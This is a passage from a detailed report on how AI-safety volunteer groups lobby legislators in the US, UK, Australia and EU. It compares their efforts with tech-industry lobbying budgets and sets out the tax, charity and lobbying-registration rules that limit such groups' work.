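The group did worse when it asked for policy changes. Its petition to the House of Representatives for mandatory safety evaluations and a pause treaty got 168 signatures, and the minister declined to commit to either. The log marks one of the group's three main goals as met because the government decided to create an AI safety institute, but at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before most of the activities in the log, Australia had already promised to "create or expand" such institutes.

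Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes the prime minister's speech of 15 July as a significant shift in the government's approach, and in August Parliament set up a joint committee on AI. According to Hastie, Duniam and Violi's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the opposition proposed the committee. All three are Liberals, and the volunteers had emailed every Liberal MP and senator about extinction risk in April. This is weak evidence of influence, just as CCL's visits to nearly every Senate office are.

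In February the volunteers emailed the industry minister, Tim Ayres, and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, among others, about AI safety. Better-connected people were also talking to ministers. In May both men and the deputy prime minister attended a roundtable in Parliament House, according to the *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* from Minderoo Foundation, a large philanthropic foundation. Minderoo had brought experts from several countries.

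### When a constituent's visit counts

The table shows how differently these systems connect a voter to a legislator. Populations are approximate.

| Legislature | People in the constituency | Members they share | Choice on the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, France | 68 million | 81 | A party |
| European Parliament, Ireland | 1.5–1.9 million | 4 or 5 | Named candidates |
| Canadian House of Commons | 120,000 | 1 | A named candidate |
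| Canadian Senate | None | None | No election |
| Australian House of Representatives | 185,000 | 1 | Named candidates |
| Australian Senate, ACT | 480,000 | 2 | A party or named candidates |
| ACT Legislative Assembly | 95,000 | 5 | Named candidates |

A visit should count for more when the constituency is small and voters choose a person instead of a list. Having several members also helps, because a Canberra resident whose first assembly member isn't interested can try four others, while a Canadian has only one MP. In most countries, someone who bothers to see a legislator is also unusually likely to vote. Australian legislators probably learn slightly less from a visit, because voting is compulsory and nearly everybody votes.

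The legislator must also be able to use the visitor's support. A member of Congress can introduce a bill and vote against her party, but an MEP can't propose a law and a Canadian backbencher rarely defies the whips. Independents such as Pocock have no whips, and they matter most when the government needs their votes. An appointed senator or an MEP elected from a closed list probably gives more weight to a visitor's expertise than to where the visitor lives.

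A French volunteer who wants a treaty would therefore do better to visit her deputy in the National Assembly, who represents a single district and can question the government that sits in the Council. She could ask about the September statement by the finance minister, Roland Lescure, that calls to slow AI down serve the interests of American AI companies.

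## Unpaid volunteers against paid technology lobbyists

Six American technology companies paid 324 people to lobby the federal government between April and June 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). That quarter, PauseAI US brought at least sixty volunteers to Congress for two days. If each lobbyist worked for these companies only one day a week, together they would have worked about 35 times as many days as the volunteers.

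The 2025 figures below come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, which did not cover Anthropic. Issue One campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics and takes its figures from the reports that lobbyists must file with the government.

| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | $5.3 million |
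| Microsoft | $10.1 million | About $3 million |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | Not counted | $1.97 million |

Meta remains the biggest spender, with $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Its spending has fallen slightly from its 2025 pace, while AI developers are increasing theirs. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more in the third quarter than a year earlier. POGO puts their total at $7.5 million, but its figures imply a higher second-quarter total than Issue One's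 do, so the growth rate is probably more reliable than the amount.

The consumer group Public Citizen searched lobbying reports filed with the House for mentions of AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026, *Generative Influence*). It found 3,570 lobbyists in 2025, about a quarter of all those registered in Washington. Counting a lobbyist once for each client, 82% worked for companies or their trade groups and 18% for everyone else, including unions, universities and advocacy organisations. These figures are a poor measure of opposition to AI safety, because a hospital association's lobbyist who mentions AI once in a year counts as much as someone who spends every day fighting a bill on superintelligence.

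### Brussels and London

The digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €97 million in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate lobbying, added up what companies declared in the EU's transparency register. They estimated that the industry has 890 full-time lobbyists, 437 of them with passes to the European Parliament, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. The 890 lobbyists outnumber the 720 MEPs. *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026) gives a figure of €73 million for 2026, but it covers only large technology companies, so it doesn't mean that spending has halved.

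The Financial Times compared the register with records of meetings at the Parliament and the Commission. Since the 2024 European election, Google has had 302 meetings, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, according to *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026). Each met officials more often than any European company did.

British ministers held more than 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between October 2024 and December 2025, according to a count of government disclosures by lgonza and a co-author, who have ties to ControlAI. At the technology department, they found 8.7 industry meetings for every non-industry one. That ratio matches their figures of 314 industry meetings out of 350, but they also give the number of non-industry meetings as 28, which would make it about 11 to one. On either count, Google and DeepMind alone had more meetings at the department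 than all the listed non-industry participants combined.

ControlAI had only about one ministerial meeting in that time, mainly because it was briefing backbenchers and peers. Nobody can make the same comparison for those briefings, because MPs don't have to disclose whom they meet. Ministers also have good reasons to see companies, which build the technology and may want to invest in Britain. But if ministers hear about AI mostly from the people selling it, they may come to see it mainly as a question of economic growth.

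### What the money buys

Lobbying budgets mostly pay for people's time. They are separate from campaign donations, and federal law doesn't let a company just give its lobbying budget to a legislator. Michael Beckel of Issue One told Fortune (2026) that companies want friends in Washington who will listen to them. Donations may help with that, since the offices in Kalla and Broockman's experiment offered meetings with senior officials to donors more often than to other constituents.

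A company's lobbyists can often help an office without asking for anything, and AI safety groups use this method too. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, Krovi, a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said that offering to answer technical questions builds trust because "you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill". Sceptics quoted in the article doubted that universities and nonprofits could keep up with the companies. There is a lot to follow, since members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI.

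Permanent staff also let a company try to change the details of a bill while legislators are still negotiating them. Issue One says Meta tried to add wording to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry complete immunity from lawsuits over children's safety and privacy. Issue One opposes Meta on this subject and may have overstated what the company sought. A volunteer who visits twice a year would probably not hear about such a change in time to object.

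*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff, offers the best-known theory of why this work matters. It argues that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them. Legislators care about far more issues than they have time for. By supplying policy information, news about who supports a bill, and labour such as drafting, a lobbyist helps a sympathetic legislator do more on an issue without changing her mind.

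Suppose a congresswoman wants to push for a hearing on AI, but her staff would need 40 hours to find witnesses, write questions and win over colleagues, and they can spare only 15. A lobbyist who does the other 25 hours of work makes the hearing possible. Giving the same help to an opponent would achieve nothing, because he doesn't want the hearing. This explains why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies, whose minds they don't need to change.

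Zelizer's experiment fits the theory fairly well, since his briefings had little effect on legislators who rarely supported a bill's sponsor. But ordinary persuasion could also explain this result, because people who half agree are easier to persuade.

### What volunteers can supply

Volunteers can provide some of this help, particularly news from the district. A lobbyist in Washington may not know that the local musicians' union is worried about AI, or that a school board member would speak at a press conference. The Pittsburgh coalition gave its member of Congress this kind of information. One PauseCon attendee also helped Veronica Escobar's office in a small way by printing a graphic of politicians' statements, which saved her staff from looking up which colleagues might support her.

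Some volunteers also have professional skills. A security engineer could explain how a company might report an AI-assisted attack, and a retired lawyer could check a draft amendment. This help would be most useful in a legislature like New Hampshire's, where members have no personal staff. PauseAI UK drafted speeches for MPs who had already agreed to speak, and ControlAI helped Alex Sobel write his amendment, but both groups have paid employees.

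Timing is harder, because an aide who needs comments on an amendment by nine the next morning can phone a lobbyist, while a volunteer may be working a night shift. The citizen advocate's lack of success with the veterans' bills suggests that trust is also a problem. A group like PauseAI US could keep a list of volunteers with particular skills and have one employee answer urgent requests, so offices have a reliable person to call.

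Constituents can also change a member's priorities, which a subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense doesn't do. Free drafting makes it easier for a congresswoman to work on AI, but she may still care more about housing. A few voters who tell her that AI frightens them give her a reason to make it a higher priority. Volunteers should therefore visit mildly sympathetic members and make the issue matter to them, and then someone with more time should help those members act.

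### Money and the status quo

Technology lobbyists have far more resources than volunteers, but resources are a poor guide to who wins. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists asked Washington lobbyists what they were working on and followed 98 of those issues from 1999 to 2002. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. Policy stayed the same on about 60% of the issues, and when it did change, the change was usually large.

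Money can matter more than the 5% suggests. Rich and poor groups often lobby on the same side, and a side that faces a well-funded opponent may raise more money itself, which hides the effect of spending. Existing policy also reflects earlier fights that wealthy groups may have won. The researchers studied issues that already had lobbyists, so they would have missed any that never attracted them. The result should still reassure volunteers that a bigger budget doesn't guarantee a win, but it doesn't show that a campaign with hardly any money can win.

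The bias towards the status quo is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a ban on superintelligence. A new federal law needs the agreement of a committee, both chambers and usually the president, and most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents can stop a bill at any of these stages, and it also dies if Congress runs out of time to consider it. Companies that are content with the current lack of federal rules on advanced AI therefore have a large advantage before they spend anything on lobbying.

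### Who has to change the law

The companies lose that advantage when they want a new law themselves. Several states have passed laws on AI, and much of the industry wants Congress to override them, which lawyers call preemption. These companies argue that they shouldn't have to follow as many as fifty sets of rules. This is a reasonable concern, although only a few states have laws on the most powerful models.

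In the first half of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* (Minkin, 2025) reports that eight of the largest technology companies spent a combined $36 million on lobbying in those months, on all subjects. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment, proposed by Marsha Blackburn, that removed the ban from a budget bill. Blackburn later cosponsored the AI Risk Evaluation Act.

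The industry's supporters then tried to avoid Congress. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state's law, and Illinois has since passed its own AI law, so Issue One's description of the order as a moratorium on AI regulation is too strong. The order may still discourage smaller states that don't want an expensive lawsuit.

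By June 2026, preemption of state AI laws was back before Congress in a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) describes a letter in which unions, consumer advocates and others say the bill would freeze states' work on AI for three years. The groups argue that the feared patchwork of state laws hasn't appeared, because states have written their few laws to be consistent with one another.

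Volunteers have a much easier job fighting preemption than seeking a ban on superintelligence. Blocking an ordinary bill in the Senate takes 41 senators, while passing a ban would take 60, plus the House and the president. Volunteers also have allies against preemption who disagree with them about extinction, such as state politicians who want to keep their powers. These advantages make PauseAI US's claim that 500 calls helped to stop preemption a little more plausible. But they also make it harder to credit the calls, because the measure lost 99 to 1 and would almost certainly have failed anyway.

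Once a state law passes, the companies have to work to remove it. That gives volunteers a good reason to lobby in state capitals, even if they think only an international treaty would be enough. It also makes federal preemption very valuable to the industry, since a single federal law could undo many state ones.

### Votes, expertise and conflicting interests

Volunteers can vote in the member's district, and most have no financial stake in the result. Congressional staff say that constituent visits influence undecided members more than lobbyists' visits do. Unlike a paid lobbyist, a volunteer can also credibly say that she gave up a day's pay to come.

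Companies can claim local standing too. A legislator's office in a district with a data centre may hear from the people who work there, and staffers tend to trust letters from a large local company's employees. Companies also know more about their own systems than anyone else. If a staffer asks what a safety test would cost, the volunteer probably can't answer and the company can, although it has a reason to give a high figure.

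The industry's greatest advantage may be its permanent lobbying presence. When a congressional aide changes jobs, a company like Meta, which had 86 lobbyists, can get to know the replacement within days.

However, POGO notes that some technology companies favour more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action was wrong to tell it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards in 2026, and OpenAI urged Congress to pass safety legislation that September. Volunteers asking for mandatory testing may therefore find that some paid lobbyists agree with them, at least until legislators decide how strict the tests should be. Those asking for a ban on superintelligence can expect much less help.

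### The Bores primary

AI developers, executives and investors also gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of this went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The total includes money from Anthropic, which has supported a group that favours AI safeguards, so it isn't a measure of spending against regulation.

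The biggest of these super PACs, Leading the Future, wants faster AI development and lighter rules. It had raised over $100 million by late June and backed candidates in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them. The groups' top target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for an open seat in Congress.

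Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also cosponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. The defeat was therefore only a partial success for the super PAC Leading the Future if it wanted a Manhattan representative who opposed AI regulation.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Encode campaigned for the RAISE Act, so Calvin had a reason to prefer this explanation. Little-known candidates also tend to gain support as voters learn who they are. Nobody can say whether the super PAC's spending helped or hurt Bores overall without knowing how he would have done if it had ignored him.

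For volunteers, the effect on other politicians probably matters more. A state legislator who sees a super PAC spend millions of dollars attacking a colleague may decide to work on something else, even if the attacks backfired. On the same day, though, Doug Fiefia won a Republican primary for the Utah state Senate after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He made the industry's political spending a campaign issue.

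A volunteer could mention both races to a nervous legislator. Fiefia's shows that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and win, although a Utah primary is much cheaper than one in Manhattan. A few dozen constituents willing to publicly support the legislator would also help.

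## What the law allows charities, nonprofits and volunteers to do

An American can ask her senator to ban superintelligence without registering or reporting anything, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. Britons and other Europeans have about the same freedom. The rules apply mostly to the organisations that recruit and train volunteers, and to the people those organisations pay. For most American groups, tax law matters more than lobbying law.

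### How much an American charity can lobby

PauseAI US is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, the charity has to stay out of election campaigns and limit its lobbying.

By default, lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, decides what is substantial case by case and, according to its guidance, considers the time of both employees and volunteers, as well as money. *Lobbying* (2026), a guide by the law firm Venable, calls the test vague. MultiState, a compliance firm, says people generally take the limit to be about 5% of activities, based on court precedent, but the guidance gives no figure. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption and owe a tax of 5% of its lobbying spending. Managers who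 knowingly approved the spending can owe another 5%.

This test does not suit lobby days. PauseCon's sixty or so volunteers lobbied for two days each, or about 120 days in total. In 2024 PauseAI US had three full-time employees, who would together work about 700 days a year. If nobody did any other work for the group, the volunteers' lobbying would be about 15% of its activity. Counting the volunteers' other unpaid work, such as organising protests, would lower that share, but a cautious lawyer would still worry.

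Most charities can avoid the problem by choosing the section 501(h) test, which counts only the money they spend on lobbying. A charity chooses it by filing Form 5768 at any time during the tax year, and the choice lasts until the charity revokes it. Churches and private foundations can't use this test. The limits below come from the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*.

| Yearly spending on the charity's purposes | Lobbying limit |
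|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000, plus 15% of the amount over $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000, plus 10% of the amount over $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000, plus 5% of the amount over $1.5 million |
| Over $17 million | $1 million |

A charity that spends $1.2 million can spend $195,000 on lobbying, which is $175,000 plus 10% of $200,000. Direct lobbying means asking legislators to act on legislation, and grassroots lobbying means urging the public to ask them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) caps grassroots lobbying at a quarter of the limit, or $48,750, but the charity could spend the whole $195,000 on direct lobbying.

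The amount in the first column of the table can be much smaller than a charity's total spending. In an official example, a charity that treats alcoholics spends $580,000 in a year, but only $320,000 counts toward that amount. Most of the rest went on buying a building and paying an outside fundraiser. The charity's lobbying limit is therefore $64,000, rather than the $112,000 the scale would give for the full $580,000.

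A charity that goes over its limit pays a tax of 25% of the excess. If the $1.2 million charity spent $235,000 on direct lobbying, it would owe $10,000. It would lose its exemption only if its lobbying averaged more than 150% of the limit over four years, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025). With a steady budget, that means more than $292,500 a year on all lobbying, or more than $73,125 on grassroots lobbying. These penalties are much milder and more predictable than the default ones, so a charity that holds lobby days seems to have little reason to stay with the default test.

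PauseAI US is smaller than the charity in the example. It wrote on its fundraising page that the $100,000 it had raised for 2025 was more than a third of the year's costs, so it expected to spend less than $300,000. Under 501(h), it could have spent at most $60,000 on lobbying that year, including $15,000 on grassroots lobbying. The limits will have risen if its budget has grown. Its tax return should show whether it has chosen the 501(h) test, because charities that have chosen it fill in a different part of the form. Charities that haven't must describe all their lobbying in detail, including meetings that volunteers held at no cost to the charity.

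### What a volunteer costs

Under 501(h), volunteers' time doesn't count as lobbying spending because the charity hasn't paid for it, but much of what a charity spends on a lobby day does. The rules are in Treasury regulation section 56.4911-2, and eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* has the current text. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity trains unpaid volunteers to go door to door with a petition supporting a bill. The money the charity spends on recruiting and training them counts as a lobbying expense, but the volunteers' own costs don't.

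Charities must also count staff pay, printing, a share of overheads and any out-of-pocket costs that people incur on the charity's behalf, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). A volunteer's flight to Washington counts only if the charity refunds her. If she pays for it herself, she can't deduct the fare from her taxes.

Suppose a charity that spends $1.2 million a year holds a lobby day for a bill. It spends $12,000 on staff time, $6,000 on training, $9,000 on volunteers' travel, and $4,000 on printing and overheads. If the whole $31,000 counts as direct lobbying, it uses about 16% of the charity's lobbying limit. If it counts as grassroots lobbying, it uses 64% of the smaller grassroots limit. The classification depends largely on whom the charity invites.

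### Inviting members and strangers

A charity that urges people to contact a legislator about a bill is ordinarily doing grassroots lobbying. But if it urges only its own members to do so, the cost counts as direct lobbying. The regulations define a member broadly, as anyone who has given more than a nominal amount of money or time. A volunteer who has spent a few weekends running a stall for PauseAI US would almost certainly qualify.

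Someone who first hears of the group through an advertisement for its lobby day is harder to classify. She will give a day of her time if she comes, but she hasn't given any when she reads the advertisement. The charity should probably treat the advertisement as grassroots lobbying. It could instead advertise an introductory workshop that takes no position on a bill, then invite people to the lobby day once they have joined the group and helped out.

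Charities often send the same email to members and non-members. They can split its cost between direct and grassroots lobbying only if more than half the recipients are members. For example, if an email costs $1,000 to write and send, and 7,000 of its 10,000 recipients are members, $700 counts as direct lobbying and $300 as grassroots lobbying. The rules differ slightly for non-members who pay for a newsletter.

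An invitation to members can also become grassroots lobbying by accident. If a group invites members to "bring a neighbour to meet your senator", it is asking them to get non-members to contact a legislator, and the whole cost then counts against the smaller limit. This is an easy mistake because grassroots groups grow mainly by having members bring their friends.

Online calling tools raise the same problem, because giving people a legislator's phone number counts as encouraging them to act. PauseAI US has been raising $10,000 for two years' use of such software. If it used the software only to get non-members to call about bills, the yearly cost of $5,000 would use up a third of the $15,000 grassroots limit estimated above.

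### A meeting without a bill, or a treaty without negotiations

A meeting counts as direct lobbying only if the visitor refers to specific legislation and expresses a view on it. The legislation can be a bill, a resolution or a specific proposal that no legislator has introduced yet. The table shows how the regulation applies to requests that AI safety volunteers make.

| Request | Is it lobbying under 501(h)? |
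|---|---|
| That a senator speak publicly about extinction risk | No |
| A hearing on the dangers of AI | Probably not, unless the visitor argues for a bill |
| Cosponsorship of the AI Risk Evaluation Act | Yes |
| A copy of New York's RAISE Act in a state where nobody has introduced one | Yes |
| A city council resolution supporting a pause | Yes |
| A treaty that no government is negotiating | No |
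| A treaty that the president's representative has begun to negotiate | Yes |

The regulation does not count discussion of broad social and economic problems as lobbying, even when Congress is considering bills on the same subject. Volunteers can therefore spend half an hour warning a staffer about superintelligence without lobbying, as long as they stick to the general problem. But a volunteer who adds "and the senator should support the bill that would fix this" is lobbying.

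Slogans are harder to classify. In one example in the eCFR, a charity asks people to send legislators coupons that say "I support a drug-free America". This isn't lobbying, because the phrase doesn't refer to a particular bill. In another, a pamphlet supporting the "President's plan for a drug-free America" is lobbying, because people widely use that phrase to mean a specific bill. "Ban superintelligence" may have become a reference to a specific bill in September 2026, when Sanders and Casar unveiled one with almost that name. A charity that told its supporters to write to Congress with those words in October would have been wise to count what it spent as lobbying.

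The regulation counts a treaty, PauseCon's main request, as legislation only once the president's representative begins negotiating with the other countries, and no such talks on halting AI had begun by April 2026. Staff time spent preparing volunteers to ask for a treaty therefore didn't count towards PauseAI US's lobbying limit, but staff time spent on the AI Risk Evaluation Act did. If a meeting covered both, the charity would need a reasonable way to divide the cost.

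This exemption would end if the president opened talks with China, just as the campaign began to succeed. From that day, every paid hour spent urging senators to support the treaty would count toward a charity's lobbying limit, and a small charity might reach that limit within weeks. The rule also covers only treaties that the president must submit to the Senate. Connor Leahy's advice to say "multilateral agreement" at PauseCon could therefore matter for tax purposes, because some international agreements don't need the Senate's consent. However, whether the rule applied would depend on the type of agreement, not on the words a volunteer used.

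The law was already shaping PauseAI US's tactics in 2024. Its *Gov't Action Kit* (2024) is a plan to send about 600 federal politicians and governors a package of books, facts and PauseAI merchandise, each mailed by a volunteer who is one of the politician's constituents. One heading reads "[NOT!] LOBBYING", and the plan promises that the kit won't include draft legislation, but it would include a booklet of legislative ideas. That booklet could still count as lobbying, because a charity's support for a specific legislative proposal counts even without the formal text of a bill. A booklet that described several options without recommending any would be much safer.

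A document that takes a position on a bill can still be exempt from the limit if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions and doesn't urge them to contact anyone. A careful 30-page report might qualify, but the two-page handout volunteers leave with a staffer probably doesn't, since it rarely has room for the other side's evidence. The charity must also be willing to give the document to people on both sides of the issue.

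Follow-up emails can be lobbying even when the office asks for them. A charity can give technical advice on a bill without it counting toward its lobbying limit if a committee or the whole legislature has requested the advice in writing. A request from one legislator's aide isn't enough. So if a senator's aide emails PauseAI US to ask what it thinks of a bill, and an employee replies that the senator should support it, the reply is direct lobbying. If the volunteer who attended the meeting replies without any help from the charity's staff, the reply doesn't count toward the limit.

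### Charities and social welfare groups

A group that wants to lobby without a limit can become a 501(c)(4), which the tax code calls a social welfare organisation. Lobbying can be its main activity as long as the legislation fits its purpose, according to *Social Welfare Organizations*. It can also campaign in elections if this isn't its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). A 501(c)(3) can't campaign at all, so PauseAI US, which is one, couldn't have endorsed Alex Bores in his primary. Its volunteers could still have knocked on doors for him in their own time.

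The main drawback of being a 501(c)(4) is that donors generally can't deduct their gifts as charitable contributions, and the group may have to tell them so when it asks for money, as the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations* explains. Groups that charge dues may also have to tell members what share of their dues pays for lobbying, or pay a tax instead. Most ordinary volunteer groups would be exempt, because this rule generally doesn't apply when nearly all the dues come from people who paid $143 or less in 2025.

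Many organisations pair a charity with a 501(c)(4). Citizens' Climate Lobby is a 501(c)(4) with a sister charity, Citizens' Climate Education, and the Center for AI Safety is a charity whose Action Fund is a 501(c)(4). Donors who want a tax deduction can pay for the charity's teaching and research, and the 501(c)(4) can lobby as much as it can afford. The two have to keep separate accounts, which is a burden for a group with only a few employees.

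Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, has several political action committees. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). By contrast, a charity with that much money could spend only $1 million a year on lobbying under 501(h), and nothing on elections.

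PauseAI US began under the legal umbrella of another charity, Manifund, before getting its own 501(c)(3) status. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, has said it is legally separate from PauseAI's international organisation particularly because it lobbies and has to follow American law closely. The international organisation has now publicly cut ties with it in a post titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. A staffer who searches for "PauseAI" before a meeting may find both organisations, so American volunteers should be ready to say which one they belong to.

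MIRI is also a 501(c)(3), according to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Stop donating to AI safety research*. The post's author replied that the distinction between the two kinds of group helps donors predict who else will fund an organisation. For a small campaign, access to other funders may matter more than the ceiling on lobbying. PauseAI US can accept deductible gifts and still spend most of its time on protests, public education and requests for a treaty, none of which has to count as lobbying.

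ControlAI describes its American work as strictly non-partisan but doesn't give its legal form on the page about that work. The form matters because the group says it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials in support of legislation against superintelligence. An American charity would have to count the cost of helping people send those messages as lobbying, mostly grassroots lobbying if the senders weren't members, while a 501(c)(4) could do the same work without limit.

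### Who has to register as a lobbyist

Unpaid constituents don't have to register under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, however often they visit lawmakers. The act defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid to lobby for a client or employer, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period.

An organisation that employs such a lobbyist must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register if it earns more than $3,500 from one client in that time. Both figures have applied since January 2025, and the next adjustment for inflation is due in 2029. Registered organisations must report their lobbying every quarter.

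PauseAI US has called Felix De Simone its dedicated lobbyist, so he probably meets the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition of a lobbyist. Whether the group must register then depends on its spending. The act covers requests about government policy in general as well as bills, so asking a House office to support a treaty can be a lobbying contact even when it isn't lobbying under tax law. However, a charity that has chosen the 501(h) test can use its tax figures to check whether it has passed the registration threshold. A charity that spends $60,000 a year on lobbying, spread evenly, would spend $15,000 a quarter and fall just under the threshold, but a national lobby day would probably push one quarter above it.

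California's rules resemble the federal ones, but the state measures payment by the month. A lobbyist there is someone who is paid $2,000 or more in a calendar month to communicate with state officials to influence legislation or regulations, or an employee whose main duties are to do so. Reimbursement for reasonable travel costs doesn't count, so a group can pay a volunteer's train fare to Sacramento without making her a lobbyist. But an organisation that spends $5,000 or more in a quarter on influencing the state government has to file a report even if it employs no lobbyist.

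New York has a lower threshold, requiring an organisation to register once it expects its lobbying pay and expenses to exceed $5,000 in a calendar year. A group that spends $1,500 a quarter on lobbying would have to register in New York but wouldn't have to report in California. New York's definition of a lobbyist also includes anyone an organisation designates to lobby for it, paid or not. In practice, the $5,000 threshold exempts nearly all volunteers, but a small group that hires a few coaches to take people to Albany should keep the receipts and check the rules first.

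### Charity and lobbying law in Britain

In England and Wales, charity law restricts a group's purpose but doesn't cap its lobbying budget. The Charity Commission's campaigning guidance, CC9, lets a charity press for a change in the law if this supports a charitable purpose, such as relieving poverty or advancing health. The charity can't make political activity its sole continuing activity, and it can't support a political party. An organisation with a political purpose, such as changing a particular law, can't be a charity.

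A medical charity could therefore ask MPs to restrict AI that helps people design viruses, and spend as much on the campaign as its trustees could justify. A group founded to win a ban on superintelligence would probably not qualify as a charity. It could argue that its purpose is to save lives, but the commission would look at what it does as well as what it says. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes the group's aim as turning loose public concern into "a focused political force", which would be hard to explain in an application for charitable status.

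PauseAI's national chapters are becoming separate legal entities that raise their own money, so charitable status affects PauseAI UK's budget. British charities can claim Gift Aid, a tax refund worth 25p for every pound that a taxpayer donates. If every donation qualified, PauseAI UK could cover its yearly costs of about £100,000 with £80,000 in donations. Without charitable status, it has to raise the full amount from donors, but it is free to make politics its only activity.

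The Lobbying Act of 2014 set up a register that covers only consultants who are paid to contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on someone else's behalf. It doesn't cover employees who lobby for their own organisation, or any contact with backbench MPs. A constituent who visits her MP's surgery therefore doesn't have to register, nor does a ControlAI employee who briefs a peer or a Google employee who meets a minister.

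The act also tightened the rules on groups that campaign around elections without standing candidates. A group must register with the Electoral Commission if, in the year before a general election, it spends more than £10,000 on campaigns that people could reasonably see as intended to influence voters. Leaflets telling voters which candidates support a ban on superintelligence could count towards that total, though private meetings with sitting MPs don't. If the prime minister calls an early election, the year can include months that have already passed, so a group planning such leaflets should keep records even when no election seems near.

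Scotland has its own, stricter law. An organisation must register after its paid staff lobby members of the Scottish Parliament face to face, including by video. Volunteers are exempt, as are most organisations with fewer than ten full-time staff. ControlAI has had between 9 and 15 employees while seeking supporters in the devolved legislatures, so the exemption for small organisations may or may not have covered it.

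### The register in Brussels

The EU's Transparency Register has no spending threshold. It covers organisations and people who try to influence EU policy or legislation, whether or not they do it for money. Registration isn't compulsory for everyone, but an organisation needs it to get long-term passes to the European Parliament or to speak at a committee's public hearing. Groups that don't represent commercial interests must declare their total budget and main sources of funding.

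The register excludes individuals who act in a strictly personal capacity and not in association with others. A woman in Lyon who writes to an MEP because AI frightens her is clearly excluded. If she goes to Brussels with eleven other PauseAI volunteers to present PauseAI's demands, she is acting in association with others, and the organisation that arranged the visit should register.

Since late 2023, all MEPs have had to publish scheduled meetings about parliamentary business that they, or assistants acting for them, hold with such organisations. Previously, only members with particular roles, such as rapporteurs and committee chairs, had to do this. Members can leave a meeting unpublished if disclosure would endanger someone or if they have another compelling reason for confidentiality. They don't have to publish chance conversations.

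MEPs' duty to publish meetings is mostly an advantage for volunteers. Members of Congress and British backbenchers have no such duty, so outsiders have to rely on campaigners' own counts. In Brussels, a researcher could look up which MEPs recorded a meeting with PauseAI after its conference in February 2026 and compare their later questions and amendments with those of other members. The list would be incomplete, because some MEPs forget to record meetings and others would treat a meeting with a lone constituent as private. A volunteer who wants her visit recorded can ask the MEP's assistant to publish it.
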